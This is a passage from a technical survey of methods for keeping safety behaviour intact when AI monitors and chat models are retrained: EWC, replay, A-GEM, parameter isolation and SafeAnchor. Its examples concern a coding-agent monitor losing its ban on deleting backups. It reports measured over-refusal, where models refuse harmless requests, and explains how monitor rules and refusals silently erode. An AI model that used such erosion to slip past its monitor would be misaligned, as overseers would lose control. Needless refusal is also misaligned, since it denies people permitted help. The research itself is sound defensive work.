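They confirmed this with invented biographies, which let them control exactly what the model had learned. Once the model could answer questions about one set of people, they trained it on a second set. Its accuracy on the first set fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 steps. They then retrained copies of the model on half of the questions about the first set and tested them on the other half, which concerned different facts. Even a copy taken at the end of training on the second set scored 96%, so the facts had survived.

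EWC raised accuracy on the old questions only from 11.2% to 13.5%, and a penalty ten times stronger lowered accuracy on both old and new questions. Zheng and colleagues found that the Fisher information did not single out the network's lowest layers, where most of the disruption began. Keeping those layers fixed raised accuracy to 44%, and replaying a fifth of the old data raised it to 77%.

Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) explain in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* how a network's knowledge can become hidden. They trained a small model on facts about two groups of invented people, with the answers for each group drawn from a separate list. They then trained it on new people with answers only from the second list, and its recall of facts about the first group collapsed. Recall partly returned as training continued without any old examples, then slowly declined.

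All the questions in this experiment share a format, so the network represents them partly in the same way. If the new answers all lie in one region of the vocabulary, each update shifts that shared part in the same direction, and the representations of all the old facts shift with it. They keep their positions relative to one another, but the network now tends to give answers from the new region. Once it has learned the new facts individually, the shared shift starts to interfere with them, and further training reverses it. Meanwhile, small changes specific to each fact build up and cause the slow decline. When Palit and colleagues subtracted the shared shift, the collapse disappeared but the slow decline remained.

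They found a similar collapse in OLMo 2 1B, a language model trained on ordinary text. When the new facts were arbitrary, training eventually restored the old ones. When the new subjects gave hints about their answers, as a type of car suggests its maker, the shared shift remained useful and the old facts never returned. Removing the strongest direction from each weight matrix's update restored most of the old facts but reduced recall of the new ones somewhat. Removing a random direction made no difference.

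A batch of monitor corrections could easily create these conditions. Two hundred log files, all labeled "acceptable", share a format that perfectly predicts the label. If the mechanism carries over from facts to verdicts, training on them would push the monitor toward "acceptable" in general, and no example in the batch would push it back. The backup ban could then stop working even though the monitor still represented backup deletions differently from other commands. Sangfor's practice of adding both harmful and harmless variations should reduce this risk.

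The guard-model results only partly fit this account. CKA is unaffected by any movement that all prompts share, so a pure shift would leave it near 1. WildGuard and LlamaGuard still scored 0.83, which suggests that they retained much of what they had learned. Granite Guardian's score of 0.00 does not fit a simple shift, but it could come from a numerical fault. Hossain and colleagues could have retrained a copy on a few old labelled prompts and tested it on others, or compared the probabilities it gave to the words "safe" and "unsafe", but they report neither test.

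Wang (2025), in *Real-Time Detection and Quantitative Analysis of Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning*, proposes an automatic check during training. The check counts forgetting as real if the internal representations of the old task have changed by more than a set threshold, and as spurious if they have changed less but the first word of the answer is now wrong. Wang reports that it identifies the type of forgetting correctly 86% to 91% of the time. Wang also finds that ordinary training secures only the first three to five tokens (words or word pieces) of an answer, which for a guard model are often the whole verdict, and that EWC does little better.

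### Penalties protect outdated corrections too

A spring's stiffness depends on how much its weight mattered to the old verdicts, even if those verdicts have since become wrong. Suppose the first weight in the example had encoded the ban on sharing source code instead of the backup ban. After the company signs its contract with the review service, new examples pull that weight from 1 toward 3, but EWC lets it reach only 1.2, a tenth of the way. The new examples would have to pull 81 times as hard to move it nine tenths of the way. *Hidden Markov Neural Networks* also notes that such methods prevent forgetting but cannot avoid outdated information.

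EWC can also give too little protection to a durable constraint, because Fisher information is an average over the old examples. Suppose only 12 of 12,000 examples involve deleting backups, and the first weight has a squared slope of 9 on those and zero on the rest. Its average importance is then 0.009, and training on the harmless logs moves it to 2.98, almost as far as with no penalty. The log exemption may have thousands of examples and a very strong penalty protecting it, so EWC would tend to keep the exemption and lose the ban on deleting backups. A team could correct this by calculating importance separately for each durable constraint and giving each its own penalty strength.

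Withdrawing a correction is also awkward. Kirkpatrick and colleagues point out that a team can either keep a separate set of penalties on changing the weights for each round of training or merge the sets into one, since the sum of two quadratic penalties is also quadratic. Separate sets require two stored numbers per weight for every round, or 16 billion numbers per round for a model with 8 billion weights. Merging saves space but combines the penalties that protect the code-sharing ban with all the others. Even with separate sets, a round that taught forty corrections has only one set for all forty, so the team would need the original examples to work out which part to remove. Removing a penalty, like deleting a training example, also leaves the correction in the weights.

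EWC's penalties for changing weights also accumulate with each new task. *Life-long phishing attack detection using continual learning* applied EWC to a phishing detector, which is closer to a monitor than an Atari agent is. Old tasks became harder to retain as new ones arrived, because fewer weights remained free to change.

Penalizing changes in outputs or internal activity has the same flaw. The old monitor's recorded answers include its outdated ones, and Hossain and colleagues compare internal activity with that of the original model throughout training. A monitor that used its launch version as the reference for years would be biased against every correction made since launch. Updating the reference after each round would remove this bias, but small losses could then add up.

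### Gradual erosion and deliberate forgetting

*The Geometry of Forgetting* (Batra, Karuturi and colleagues, ICML 2026) estimates the loss of a model's safety behaviour as ½δᵀ*F*δ, where δ is the change that an update makes to the weights and *F* is the Fisher information for that behaviour. This formula extends the calculation behind the last column of the two-weight table to include interactions between weights.

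They find that the damage from a series of updates follows a quadratic law. In the two-weight monitor, for example, if one round of training moves the first weight by 0.2, the added error is ½ × 9 × 0.2², or 0.18. After ten rounds in the same direction, the weight has moved by 2 and the added error is 18, a hundred times as much. If the rounds pulled in unrelated directions, the damage would grow only about tenfold. So a team that resets its reference every week and checks only the latest round could approve ten harmless-looking updates and lose the backup ban.

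Batra and colleagues also calculate an "alignment tax", the performance on a new task that a team must give up to keep the damage within a limit. In the two-weight example, a team that caps the added error on old cases at 0.5 can't reduce the error on the new batch below 1.7.

Across 30 tasks on LLaMA-3-8B, their predictions accounted for 99.1% of the variation in the actual damage. A simpler version that treats each weight separately, as EWC does, was less accurate. However, *Continual Learning through Control Minimization* (2026) warns that the underlying formula holds only for small updates, so it might have been no use in predicting a collapse like Granite Guardian's.

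A team can use the same mathematics to make a model forget something on purpose. Batra and colleagues compute one Fisher matrix for the material to forget and another for the material to keep, then look for the directions in which changing the weights does the most damage to the former relative to the latter. Suppose the two weights have importances of 1 and 4 for the code-sharing ban, and 9 and 0.25 for everything worth keeping. Moving the first weight does one ninth as much damage to the ban as to the rest, and moving the second does sixteen times as much, so the team should move the second.

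Removing an outdated rule this way works well only if it depends on different weights from the rules the team wants to keep. A ban on sending source code to outside services may share most of its weights with a ban on sending passwords there, and in that case no weight update removes one without weakening the other. The team also needs examples of the outdated rule to calculate its Fisher matrix, so it has to keep them after removing them from the training data.

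Batra and colleagues' method did better at forgetting, retention and safety than the other methods they tested on TOFU, a benchmark in which models must forget facts about invented authors. A model that has forgotten a fact may have no answer, but a monitor must still give a verdict on every case. For the code-sharing ban, returning to the old default happens to be right, because the monitor allowed such uploads before anyone corrected it. If the company had instead banned something it used to allow, reviewers would have to teach the monitor the new rule as well as make it forget the old permission.

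A monitor may still hold a rule it seems to have forgotten. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025) tested six unlearning methods on two language models and found that a small amount of further training often restored the original behaviour. The code-sharing ban could likewise return when reviewers next train the monitor on real leaks that resemble the approved uploads. To catch this, the team would have to keep a set of approved uploads with their new labels and test the monitor on them after every update.

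## Rehearsing old safety examples while a model learns new tasks

Alpaca, the set of everyday instructions that damaged Granite Guardian, had weakened chat models three years earlier. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) trained two chat models on Alpaca for a single pass, then gave them 330 harmful instructions. A GPT-4 judge gave the worst harmfulness score to 31.8% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's replies, up from 5.5% before the training, and to 16.1% of Llama-2-7b-Chat's, up from 0.3%. Mixing 500 safety examples into the Alpaca data lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's share to 19.7%, still far above the original 5.5%, and 1,000 examples did no better, at 22.1%. Qi and colleagues expected rehearsal to fall short because OpenAI had used human feedback to teach the model its original refusals, while the added examples only gave it refusals to imitate.

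Later experiments got much better results from rehearsal, partly because they used the stored examples in other ways.

### How stored examples enter training

Plain replay draws old examples from a fixed-size buffer and trains on them the same way it trains on new ones.

The buffer is smaller than the full history, so a team needs a rule for what to keep. The standard rule is reservoir sampling. In a buffer with *M* places, the first *M* examples go in. After that, example number *n* enters with probability *M*/*n* and replaces a stored example chosen at random. Every example seen so far then has the same chance, *M*/*n*, of being in the buffer, and the team doesn't need to know in advance how many will arrive.

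If every correction has an equal chance of staying in the buffer, a rare rule can lose all its examples. Suppose the coding monitor has received 10,000 corrections and its buffer holds 500, so each correction has a 5% chance of being kept. On average, the buffer then keeps 0.6 of the twelve examples of the ban on deleting backups, and the chance that it keeps none is 0.95¹², or 54%. A team can avoid this by reserving places in the buffer for each rule.

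Dark experience replay (DER) stores each example with the logits the model produced for it, which are the raw scores that a network converts into probabilities. In later training, the model processes the stored example again and is penalized according to the squared distance between its new logits and the stored ones. Logits of 1.5 for "unsafe" and 1.2 for "safe" show that the model only slightly favored "unsafe", which a label alone would not show. A variant called DER++ also trains on the stored label.

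Average gradient episodic memory (A-GEM) doesn't train on the stored examples at all, but uses them to check each update. A gradient gives the rate at which the error rises as each weight increases, and training moves the weights in the opposite direction. A-GEM calculates one gradient, *g*, for the new examples and another, *m*, for examples from the buffer. If the dot product *g*·*m* is zero or positive, a small update should not raise the error on the stored examples, so A-GEM leaves it alone. If the dot product is negative, A-GEM replaces *g* with

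*g* − (*g*·*m* / *m*·*m*) *m*

For example, a monitor with two weights might have a gradient of *g* = (3, −5) on the new examples and *m* = (1, 1) on the stored ones. Their dot product is 3 − 5 = −2, so the two gradients conflict. Since *m*·*m* = 2, the formula gives (3, −5) + (1, 1) = (4, −4), whose dot product with *m* is zero. With a learning rate of 0.01, the original update would lower the error on the new examples by about 0.34 and raise the error on the stored ones by about 0.02. The corrected update would lower the new error by about 0.32 and leave the stored error roughly unchanged.

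This protection applies only to the average over the stored examples. An update can still weaken the backup ban if it improves the monitor's verdicts on something else in the buffer by the same amount. A-GEM also cannot restore a lesson the monitor has already started to forget, since it only removes the harmful part of each update.

### Six methods compared on three tasks

In *Unforgotten Safety*, Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) compared these methods in a setting where a company fine-tunes models on its customers' data. They safety-trained LLaMA2-7B, a small open language model, on 5,000 harmful requests with refusals and 5,000 harmless requests that resembled harmful ones. They then trained a LoRA adapter on one of three tasks: 5,000 school maths problems (GSM8K), 5,000 film-review sentences to classify as positive or negative (SST2), or 10,000 Python exercises. The methods that use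 a buffer had 250 safety examples each for maths and reviews and 500 for code, equal to 5% of the number of task examples.

Besides DER and A-GEM, they tested Refresh Learning, which replays stored examples but makes the model unlearn slightly before each update. They also tested MagMax, which needs no stored examples and merges the weights of the safety-trained and task-trained models. The other two methods were EWC and learning without forgetting, which here kept the activations of the network's last hidden layer steady instead of its outputs. The table gives the attack success rate, averaged over three sets of harmful requests, and the task score, both in percent.

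| Method | Maths: attacks | Maths: solved | Reviews: attacks | Reviews: correct | Code: attacks | Code: solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 66.0 | 24.8 | 6.2 | 95.4 | 46.4 | 20.7 |
| DER | 0.5 | 22.0 | 0.7 | 94.4 | 0.5 | 18.9 |
| A-GEM | 0.9 | 22.6 | 1.6 | 95.4 | 0.4 | 20.7 |
| Refresh Learning | 0.2 | 22.0 | 0.2 | 87.3 | 0.0 | 20.1 |
| Learning without forgetting | 2.7 | 20.4 | 2.1 | 94.5 | 4.3 | 18.9 |
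| MagMax | 16.0 | 22.8 | 2.2 | 90.4 | 9.3 | 14.6 |
| EWC | 44.8 | 23.8 | 1.6 | 92.2 | 8.7 | 8.5 |

All three methods that store old examples kept the attack success rate below 2% on every task. Alssum and colleagues write that DER and A-GEM lowered task performance by less than two points, but their table shows losses of 2.8 and 2.2 points on maths. Those losses are 14 and 11 problems on a 500-problem test, which could easily be chance. EWC's weakness is much clearer, since it left the model answering 44.8% of harmful requests after the maths training and lowered performance on code by 12 points.

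They then made the task harder by replacing a tenth of the customer's data with harmful requests and harmful answers. This time they included SafeInstr, which is essentially plain replay because it mixes safety examples into the training data. These are the attack success rates, again in percent:

| Method | Maths | Reviews | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 76.7 | 78.3 | 86.9 |
| SafeInstr (plain replay) | 5.8 | 6.4 | 7.2 |
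| DER | 2.3 | 5.9 | 1.7 |
| A-GEM | 16.6 | 15.0 | 6.8 |

A-GEM did much worse than it had with clean data. Alssum and colleagues point out that gradient projection struggles when two objectives contradict each other, as refusing and answering harmful requests do. DER and plain replay also keep teaching the model to refuse, which A-GEM never does, and this probably matters too.

DER kept the attack success rate to 4.8% even when 30% of the maths data was harmful. With Learning without Forgetting, the rate rose from 2.7% when 10% of the data was harmful to 55.6% when 20% was. The method's rates for clean data and 10% harmful data are identical on all three tasks, which suggests that one set of figures was copied by mistake.

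Avoiding gradient conflict, as A-GEM does, may also not be enough to preserve safety when a model trains on harmless data. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) fine-tuned models on the 100 harmless examples whose gradients conflicted least with safety. The attack success rate was lower than with 100 random examples, but it still exceeded 52%, so an absence of conflict at the start doesn't guarantee safety. A-GEM may well do better than a selection made before training, because it checks for conflict again at every update.

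Rehearsal needed few stored examples in these experiments. Cutting the number from 250 to 50 raised DER's attack success rate on the partly harmful maths data from 2.3% to only 3.5%. However, models trained with DER refused 9% to 16% of harmless requests that looked dangerous, compared with about 1% after ordinary fine-tuning. Alssum and colleagues don't give the rate before fine-tuning, so it is unclear whether DER caused these refusals or preserved them.

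### Replay can preserve old mistakes

A later experiment separated the effect of stored labels from that of stored outputs. In *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026) trained chat models successively on writing code, summarizing German text and answering science questions. They replayed the same 500 examples throughout, 350 of them harmful requests with refusals and 150 harmless requests with helpful answers.

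The two main models started with opposite faults. Before any training, Mistral-7B-Instruct answered 52.1% of harmful requests. Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered only 5.8%, but it refused 72.4% of a set of harmless requests chosen to look dangerous. The table shows what happened to both rates, in percent, averaged over three task orders.

| Training | Mistral: harmful answered | Mistral: harmless refused | Llama: harmful answered | Llama: harmless refused |
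|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.1 | 13.0 | 5.8 | 72.4 |
| Tasks only | 69.6 | 3.9 | 38.3 | 11.1 |
| Replay with labels | 1.0 | 66.4 | 1.2 | 77.2 |
| Replay with stored outputs (DER) | 46.7 | 18.1 | 4.9 | 74.9 |
| Both (DER++) | 7.1 | 60.5 | 1.4 | 72.3 |

DER kept both models close to their original behavior, including Mistral's tendency to comply with harmful requests and Llama's needless refusals. This probably explains DER's strong results in *Unforgotten Safety*, where the stored outputs came from a model that had just undergone safety training.

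The team should store the monitor's output in a DER buffer only after the monitor has learned the correction, or store just the label. Suppose the coding monitor wrongly allows the deletion of a backup folder, and the team adds this case to the buffer with the output the monitor gave at the time. Every later round of training would then teach the monitor to make the same mistake.

Replaying labels fixed Mistral's original fault, but it also made the model refuse two thirds of the harmless requests that looked dangerous. Scores on the three tasks hardly changed, so a team that watched only those would have missed this. The equivalent in a monitor would be a jump in the false positive rate on borderline cases, such as a real recovery drill that reads like the old jailbreak.

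Ruellan and Benavides-Prado repeated the DER++ training of Mistral for two task orders with more harmless examples in the buffer, which now held 250 examples of each kind. Needless refusals fell by 11 to 15 points, while the share of harmful requests answered rose by 1 to 6 points.

Replay also made the order of the tasks much less important. Without it, Llama answered 10.4% of harmful requests after training on science questions first, but an average of 47.7% when science questions came last. Mistral answered between 57.9% and 76.2%, depending on which of the six orders was used. With DER++, Mistral answered between 6.2% and 8.8% across all six orders. This is encouraging for monitors, because nobody chooses the order in which corrections arrive.

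### Which examples to store

Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*, looked for the most useful safety examples, an approach they call behaviour-aware sampling. They fine-tuned LLaMA 2 7B on 20,000 Alpaca examples plus 50 safety examples of one of four kinds: refusals of harmful requests, safe answers to harmful requests, needless refusals of harmless requests, and helpful answers to harmless requests. Refusals of harmful requests reduced harmful output the most.

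Next, they used only refusals of harmful requests and drew them evenly from harm categories that a language model had assigned. The table shows the percentage of adversarial prompts that got an unsafe answer with this method and with random choice from the same pool of 2,483 safety examples.

| Safety examples added | Random | Refusals, spread evenly |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50.7 | 46.9 |
| 100 | 38.7 | 31.4 |
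| 150 | 27.4 | 20.4 |
| 250 | 14.4 | 11.9 |
| 1,000 | 7.1 | 6.3 |

Careful selection helped at every size, but adding more examples helped more. For instance, 150 random examples did better than 100 selected ones. Even 100 examples add only 0.5% to the Alpaca data (the paper's abstract gives 0.05%, apparently by mistake).

Pham and colleagues also found that as they added more safety examples, the model refused more harmless requests and the gains in safety shrank. They conclude that a small, well-chosen set is better than a large one. The right size depends on how much harm a missed attack does compared with a needless refusal, and a chat company may weigh these differently from a team that monitors a coding agent.

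These three studies all tested chat models, so their percentages don't carry over to monitors, which output verdicts rather than replies. Spreading the examples across categories should carry over well, because it reserves places for each rule. The backup ban would then keep its examples however many log files arrived. Storing only refusals would work badly for a monitor, because the equivalent is a buffer full of violations, which would push the monitor toward flagging everything. It would also leave the monitor with nothing to rehearse for corrections that consist entirely of acceptable cases, such as the exemption for the build tool's log format.

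### When a stored label becomes wrong

All these methods rely on the buffer's contents being correct. After the contract with the code-review service, plain replay would keep reinforcing the old ban on uploads until someone relabelled the stored examples. With DER, relabelling isn't enough, because the stored logits still favour the old verdict.

A-GEM could block the new policy completely. If the monitor trains on an approved upload labelled acceptable, and the buffer holds the same upload labelled as a violation, the two gradients point in opposite directions. For example, if *m* = (1, 1) and *g* = (−2, −2), the dot product is −4, so the formula gives (−2, −2) + 2 × (1, 1) = (0, 0), and the monitor learns nothing from the new example. Other examples in the buffer would weaken this effect, but A-GEM would still protect the outdated rule.

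Reservoir sampling is slow to replace outdated examples. Ashrafee, Kozal and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Holistic Continual Learning under Concept Drift with Adaptive Memory Realignment* that if a buffer holds *K* classes in equal shares, *n* new examples of a changed class replace only about *n*/*K* of its old ones. In a buffer with 5,000 places and ten classes, 200 new examples would remove about 20 of the 500 outdated ones. This estimate is optimistic because it assumes that every new example enters the buffer, while reservoir sampling admits a smaller share as the total number of examples seen grows.

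Their alternative, Adaptive Memory Realignment, looks for outdated examples and replaces them all at once. It works on image classifiers, not chat models or monitors, and follows these steps:

1. When a familiar class reappears, a separate network with fixed weights measures how uncertain it is about each stored image of that class and each new one.
2. A statistical test, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, compares the two sets of scores. It finds the level of uncertainty at which they differ most. If 80% of the stored images fall below some level but only 30% of the new ones do, the gap is at least 50 points.
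3. If the gap is larger than a set threshold, the method deletes every stored image of that class and fills the empty places with new labelled images.
4. Training then continues with the updated buffer.

Ashrafee and colleagues tested this on standard image collections by bringing back old classes with their pixels rearranged. They compared it with full relearning, which trains on a complete new set of labelled images for the changed classes. The table gives final accuracy in percent for plain replay with 5,000 places. The classes changed twice in the first two collections and four times in the others.

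| Image collection | No change | Changed, old buffer | Changed, realigned buffer | Changed, full relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 80.6 | 58.8 | 92.5 | 90.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 66.2 | 36.1 | 65.3 | 63.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | 22.9 | 11.0 | 24.1 | 22.1 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 9.9 | 7.1 | 8.6 | 9.4 |

Replacing the stale images recovered most or all of the lost accuracy and roughly matched full relearning. Results varied more with other forms of replay. With SER, one of these forms, and a buffer of only 500 images, realignment reached 48.7% on CIFAR-10 after two changes, compared with 59.6% for full relearning. On Tiny-ImageNet with the same buffer size, realignment did worse than leaving the old images alone.

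The savings in labelling also depend on the size of the buffer. For a single change in CIFAR-10, full relearning needs about 20,000 new labels, for four classes of 5,000 images each. Refilling the buffer needs at most 500 or 5,000 labels, depending on its capacity. Ashrafee and colleagues describe the savings as orders of magnitude, which fits only the smaller buffer.

With plain replay on CIFAR-10, two changes cost about 5 points of accuracy when the buffer held 500 examples and 30 points when it held 5,000. The larger buffer still gave better accuracy overall, but it lost most of its advantage. Ashrafee and colleagues suggest that a model with a small buffer forgets the outdated images sooner, which makes the new ones easier to learn. A monitoring team that stores more examples to protect its durable constraints should therefore expect outdated ones to do more damage.

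Real-world changes are often harder to detect than rearranged pixels. With photographs from 2004–2005 and 2012–2014, the uncertainty test detected the change only about half the time. Ashrafee and colleagues switched to comparing the network's internal features, which detected nearly all of the changes. Plain replay then reached 51.5% with realignment, 47.5% with full relearning and 44.3% with the old buffer. With another form of replay, full relearning did better than realignment, at 59.3% to 53.0%.

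This method would miss the change in the code-sharing policy. In the image tests, the appearance of a class changes while its label stays the same. An upload to the code-review service looks the same before and after the contract, so the fixed network's uncertainty would not change and the test would detect no change in policy.

Ashrafee and colleagues acknowledge that full replacement can also discard variants that remain relevant. For example, if attackers switched to a new style of jailbreak, the test might detect the change and remove every stored jailbreak, including templates that still work.

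*Class-Incremental Experience Replay for Continual Learning under Concept Drift* (Korycki and Krawczyk, 2021) deals with labels that change, as when a recommendation system's user starts to dislike something they used to like. The method groups similar stored examples into clusters and records the labels of the last 100 examples that arrived near each cluster. If enough of these labels differ from the cluster's label, the whole cluster switches to the new majority label.

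Even before the switch, the method replays a disputed cluster less often. If the two most common labels in the record appear *a* and *b* times, the probability of replaying an example from that cluster is tanh(4(*a* − *b*)/(*a* + *b*)). The probability is almost 100% with 90 old labels and 10 new ones, 66% with 60 old and 40 new, and zero with 50 of each. If reviewers labelled approved uploads as they came in, the coding monitor would stop rehearsing the old ban after about fifty of them, no matter how long the ban had been in force.

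Similar cases can need different verdicts. An upload to the approved service may fall into the same cluster as a leak to a stranger's server, and switching the cluster's label to acceptable would allow both. The method splits a cluster when its most common label is less than 1.5 times as common as the next. But if approved uploads far outnumber leaks, the cluster will stay whole.

The method also puts rare rules at risk because it deletes clusters that have registered fewer than 40 examples. A ban learned from a dozen cases could disappear. A team can avoid both problems by tagging each stored example with the rule behind it. When the contract arrives, the team can replace the examples of uploads to that one service with versions that have new labels and stored outputs, and leave the examples for leaks and the backup ban unchanged.

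## Limiting which parameters an update may change

Rehearsal lets every weight move and relies on stored examples to pull the important ones back. Parameter isolation restricts the movement itself.

The simplest version gives each task its own network. In *Progressive Neural Networks*, Rusu, Rabinowitz and colleagues (2016) trained a network on one video game, froze it, and added a second network, or column, for the next game. The new column also receives the outputs of the frozen column's layers, so it can use what the old column learned without changing it. This rules out forgetting, but the model grows with every task, and someone has to choose the right column for each input. The new columns also used only a fraction of their added capacity.

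*PackNet* (Mallya and Lazebnik, 2017) fits several tasks into one network. After training on a task, it sets the smallest 50% or 75% of that task's weights in each layer to zero, briefly retrains the rest, and freezes them. Training on the next task changes only the freed weights, but the network can still use the frozen ones. A mask records which weights each task uses. When three tasks were added to an image classifier, its error on the original task rose from 28.4% to 29.3% during the first pruning and then stayed there. With another method, Learning without Forgetting, it rose to 39.2%. PackNet eventually runs out of free weights. If 75% of the weights trained on each task are freed, 0.75¹⁰, or about 6%, of the network's weights are still free after ten tasks. If half are freed each time, only 0.1% are.

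Choosing a mask would be awkward for a monitor, because it has to read a command before it can tell whether the backup ban or the log exemption applies. *Orthogonal Subspace Learning for Language Model Continual Learning* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) avoids this choice by training a separate LoRA adapter for each task, freezing it, and adding the outputs of all the adapters together. A penalty keeps each new adapter's directions perpendicular to those of the earlier ones. After 15 language tasks, the method, O-LoRA, averaged 69.6% accuracy. Separate adapters without the penalty averaged 61.2%, and a single adapter trained on every task in turn averaged 1.6%. Separate models, each used only on its own task, reached 78.1%, so combining the adapters instead of selecting the right one still loses some accuracy.

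### Finding and protecting the directions behind safety

O-LoRA protects tasks that earlier adapters learned, but a chat model's refusals come from safety training that took place before the first adapter existed. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *SafeAnchor*, adapted Llama-2-7B-Chat to medicine, law and programming, one after another. Its safety score fell from 91.4 to 43.6 with an ordinary adapter and to 48.7 with O-LoRA. Their own method, SafeAnchor, looks for the directions that safety behaviour depends on and keeps new training away from them. It works as follows:

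1. Run 500 examples through the model, including harmful requests with refusals and harmless requests with helpful answers. Calculate the Fisher information for the adapter's weights, as EWC does, but also record how the weights act together.
2. Keep the directions that account for 90% of the total Fisher information. About eight were enough for each matrix that the adapter modifies, out of 131,072 dimensions.
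3. While training on the new domain, remove the part of each gradient that lies along those directions. An extra penalty, the anchor loss, discourages changes in the model's answers to the 500 examples.
4. After each domain, test the model on 200 other harmful prompts, using LlamaGuard to recognize refusals. If the refusal rate is below 95% of its starting value, train for 200 more steps on a mixture of safety examples and domain data.
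5. Measure the directions again and merge them with the old ones.

A monitor with two weights is enough to show what the projection in step 3 does. Suppose its verdict on backup deletions depends on the score 0.6θ₁ + 0.8θ₂, so the protected direction is *v* = (0.6, 0.8). A batch of harmless log files would move the weights along *u* = (2, 1). SafeAnchor replaces this with

*u* − (*u*·*v*)*v* = (2, 1) − 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6)

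The backup score now changes by 0.6 × 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.6 = 0, so the ban is preserved. But with a learning rate of 0.01, the projected update lowers the error on the log files by only 0.01, compared with about 0.05 for the original update. How much of the improvement is lost depends on how much the original update overlaps with *v*. An update of (4, −3) is perpendicular to *v* and passes unchanged, while (3, 4) lies entirely along *v* and is removed completely.

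Unlike A-GEM, SafeAnchor removes movement along *v* both ways, so new examples can't strengthen the backup ban either. Oddly, the replay in step 4 also uses projected gradients, so it must restore refusals without moving the weights along the directions that refusals depend on most.

Strict projection can slow learning too much, so SafeAnchor adds back part of the removed component where safety is less sensitive to changes. If it adds back a quarter, the update becomes (0.8, −0.6) + 0.25 × (1.2, 1.6) = (1.1, −0.2), and the backup score moves by 0.5 instead of 2.

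The protection may also be weaker than the formula suggests. Guo and colleagues trained with AdamW, which rescales each weight's gradient separately, and they seem to project the gradient before this rescaling. On its first step, AdamW would turn (0.8, −0.6) into roughly (1, −1), which would lower the backup score by 0.2 times the learning rate.

### Safety scores over five domains

The safety score is the average of three percentages: harmful prompts refused, truthful answers, and freedom from social bias. Each domain had 5,000 training examples. Guo and colleagues later added finance and science to the sequence.

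| Method | Start | Medicine | Law | Code | Finance | Science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adapter | 91.4 | 78.3 | 61.5 | 43.6 | 32.7 | 24.9 |
| 10% safety examples mixed in | 91.4 | 82.5 | 73.8 | 64.8 | 57.2 | 50.9 |
| SafeGrad (removes gradients that conflict with safety) | 91.4 | 84.1 | 76.2 | 67.4 | 60.5 | 54.3 |
| SafeAnchor | 91.4 | 89.8 | 87.1 | 85.2 | 83.4 | 81.6 |

SafeAnchor lost about two points per domain and showed no sign of levelling off. At that rate, its score would take about twelve domains to fall to 67.4, which SafeGrad reached after three. A batch of monitor corrections is usually much smaller than 5,000 examples and would probably do less damage, but a monitor that runs for years receives many of them. The order of the first three domains hardly mattered, with final scores between 83.9 and 85.2 in all six orders. On Mistral-7B-Instruct, SafeAnchor fell from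 88.7 to 82.6, while an ordinary adapter ended at 39.2.

Mixing in safety examples did surprisingly badly, given how well replay worked for Ruellan and Benavides-Prado over three tasks. But the scores aren't directly comparable, because two thirds of this score measures truthfulness and bias, which rehearsing refusals may not protect.

The next table shows the results of adding SafeAnchor's components one at a time. The domain score is the average performance on medicine, law and code after all three rounds of training.

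| Version | Safety | Domain |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adapter | 43.6 | 62.7 |
| Directions measured but not used | 44.2 | 62.5 |
| Strict projection | 79.6 | 58.3 |
| Relaxed projection | 82.4 | 60.8 |
| Anchor loss added | 83.7 | 61.1 |
| Safety test and replay added (full method) | 85.2 | 61.4 |
| Full method, directions never updated | 80.1 | 61.0 |

Projection appears to account for most of the effect, but Guo and colleagues didn't test the anchor loss or the replay without it, and the anchor loss alone might have prevented much of the damage. Relaxing the projection improved safety by 2.8 points, which is strange because it allows more movement along the protected directions. Guo and colleagues don't explain why this happened.

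The safety test triggered a replay after 3 of 15 rounds of training, once after training on law and twice after training on code. Guo and colleagues repeated the two replays that followed code, varying their length, starting from an average of 86.1.

| Replay steps | Safety after repair | Change in domain score | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 88.0 | −0.2 | 2.5 |
| 200 | 88.9 | −0.3 | 5.0 |
| 400 | 89.1 | −0.7 | 10.1 |

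They chose 200 steps. Using 400 doubles the time, and the further gain of 0.2 points could easily be chance with only two runs.

Some of these figures conflict. The test is supposed to measure refusals on 200 prompts, but its threshold of 86.83 is 95% of 91.4, the starting value of the three-part score. If the test did use that score, every run should have ended above 86.83, yet the average was 85.2. One run's reading of 86.4 can't be a percentage of 200 prompts unless the researchers averaged several tests. The paper also gives the same domain score, 61.4, after each of the medicine, law and code stages, although the model had not yet trained on code after the first two. SafeAnchor's lead over the other methods is large, but its exact rate of erosion is less certain than the small error margins imply.

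A single average can also hide the loss of a rare rule. If a monitor initially catches 183 of 200 test violations, a threshold set at 95% of that score lets it miss nine more without triggering a repair. If only two of the 200 cases involve backups, the monitor could forget the backup ban completely and still stay above the threshold.

### Whether safety has directions of its own

SafeAnchor's approach can protect safety without much hindering other learning only if the protected directions matter much more for safety than for anything else. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, found evidence against this in five Llama and Qwen models. They extracted the main directions of the weight changes that safety training had produced. Then they fine-tuned the models on maths problems mixed with harmful examples, and removed the part of the finished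 update that lay along those directions. The models became less harmful but also worse at maths, and their maths scores fell faster than when the researchers removed random directions. Training of any kind seems to have a large effect along these directions.

Guo and colleagues found that eight directions capture most of the sensitivity of safety answers, though other behaviour may depend on the same directions. Still, their strict projection lowered scores on domain tasks by only 4.4 points. They apply it at every training step, so the model may still learn the task another way, whereas Ponkshe and colleagues removed parts of an update after training had ended.

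Updates to a monitor probably overlap more than updates to a chat model. Answering medical questions and refusing requests are fairly different skills for a chat model, whereas every correction to a monitor changes the same kind of verdict. A new rule about deleting logs could need many of the directions that the backup ban already uses.

The directions also change as the model trains. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) shows mathematically how training that at first avoids the safety directions can later move into them, because the gradient changes as the weights move. Under the paper's assumptions, early movement into those directions grows with the square of training time and the damage grows with its fourth power, so training for twice as long would do sixteen times the damage.

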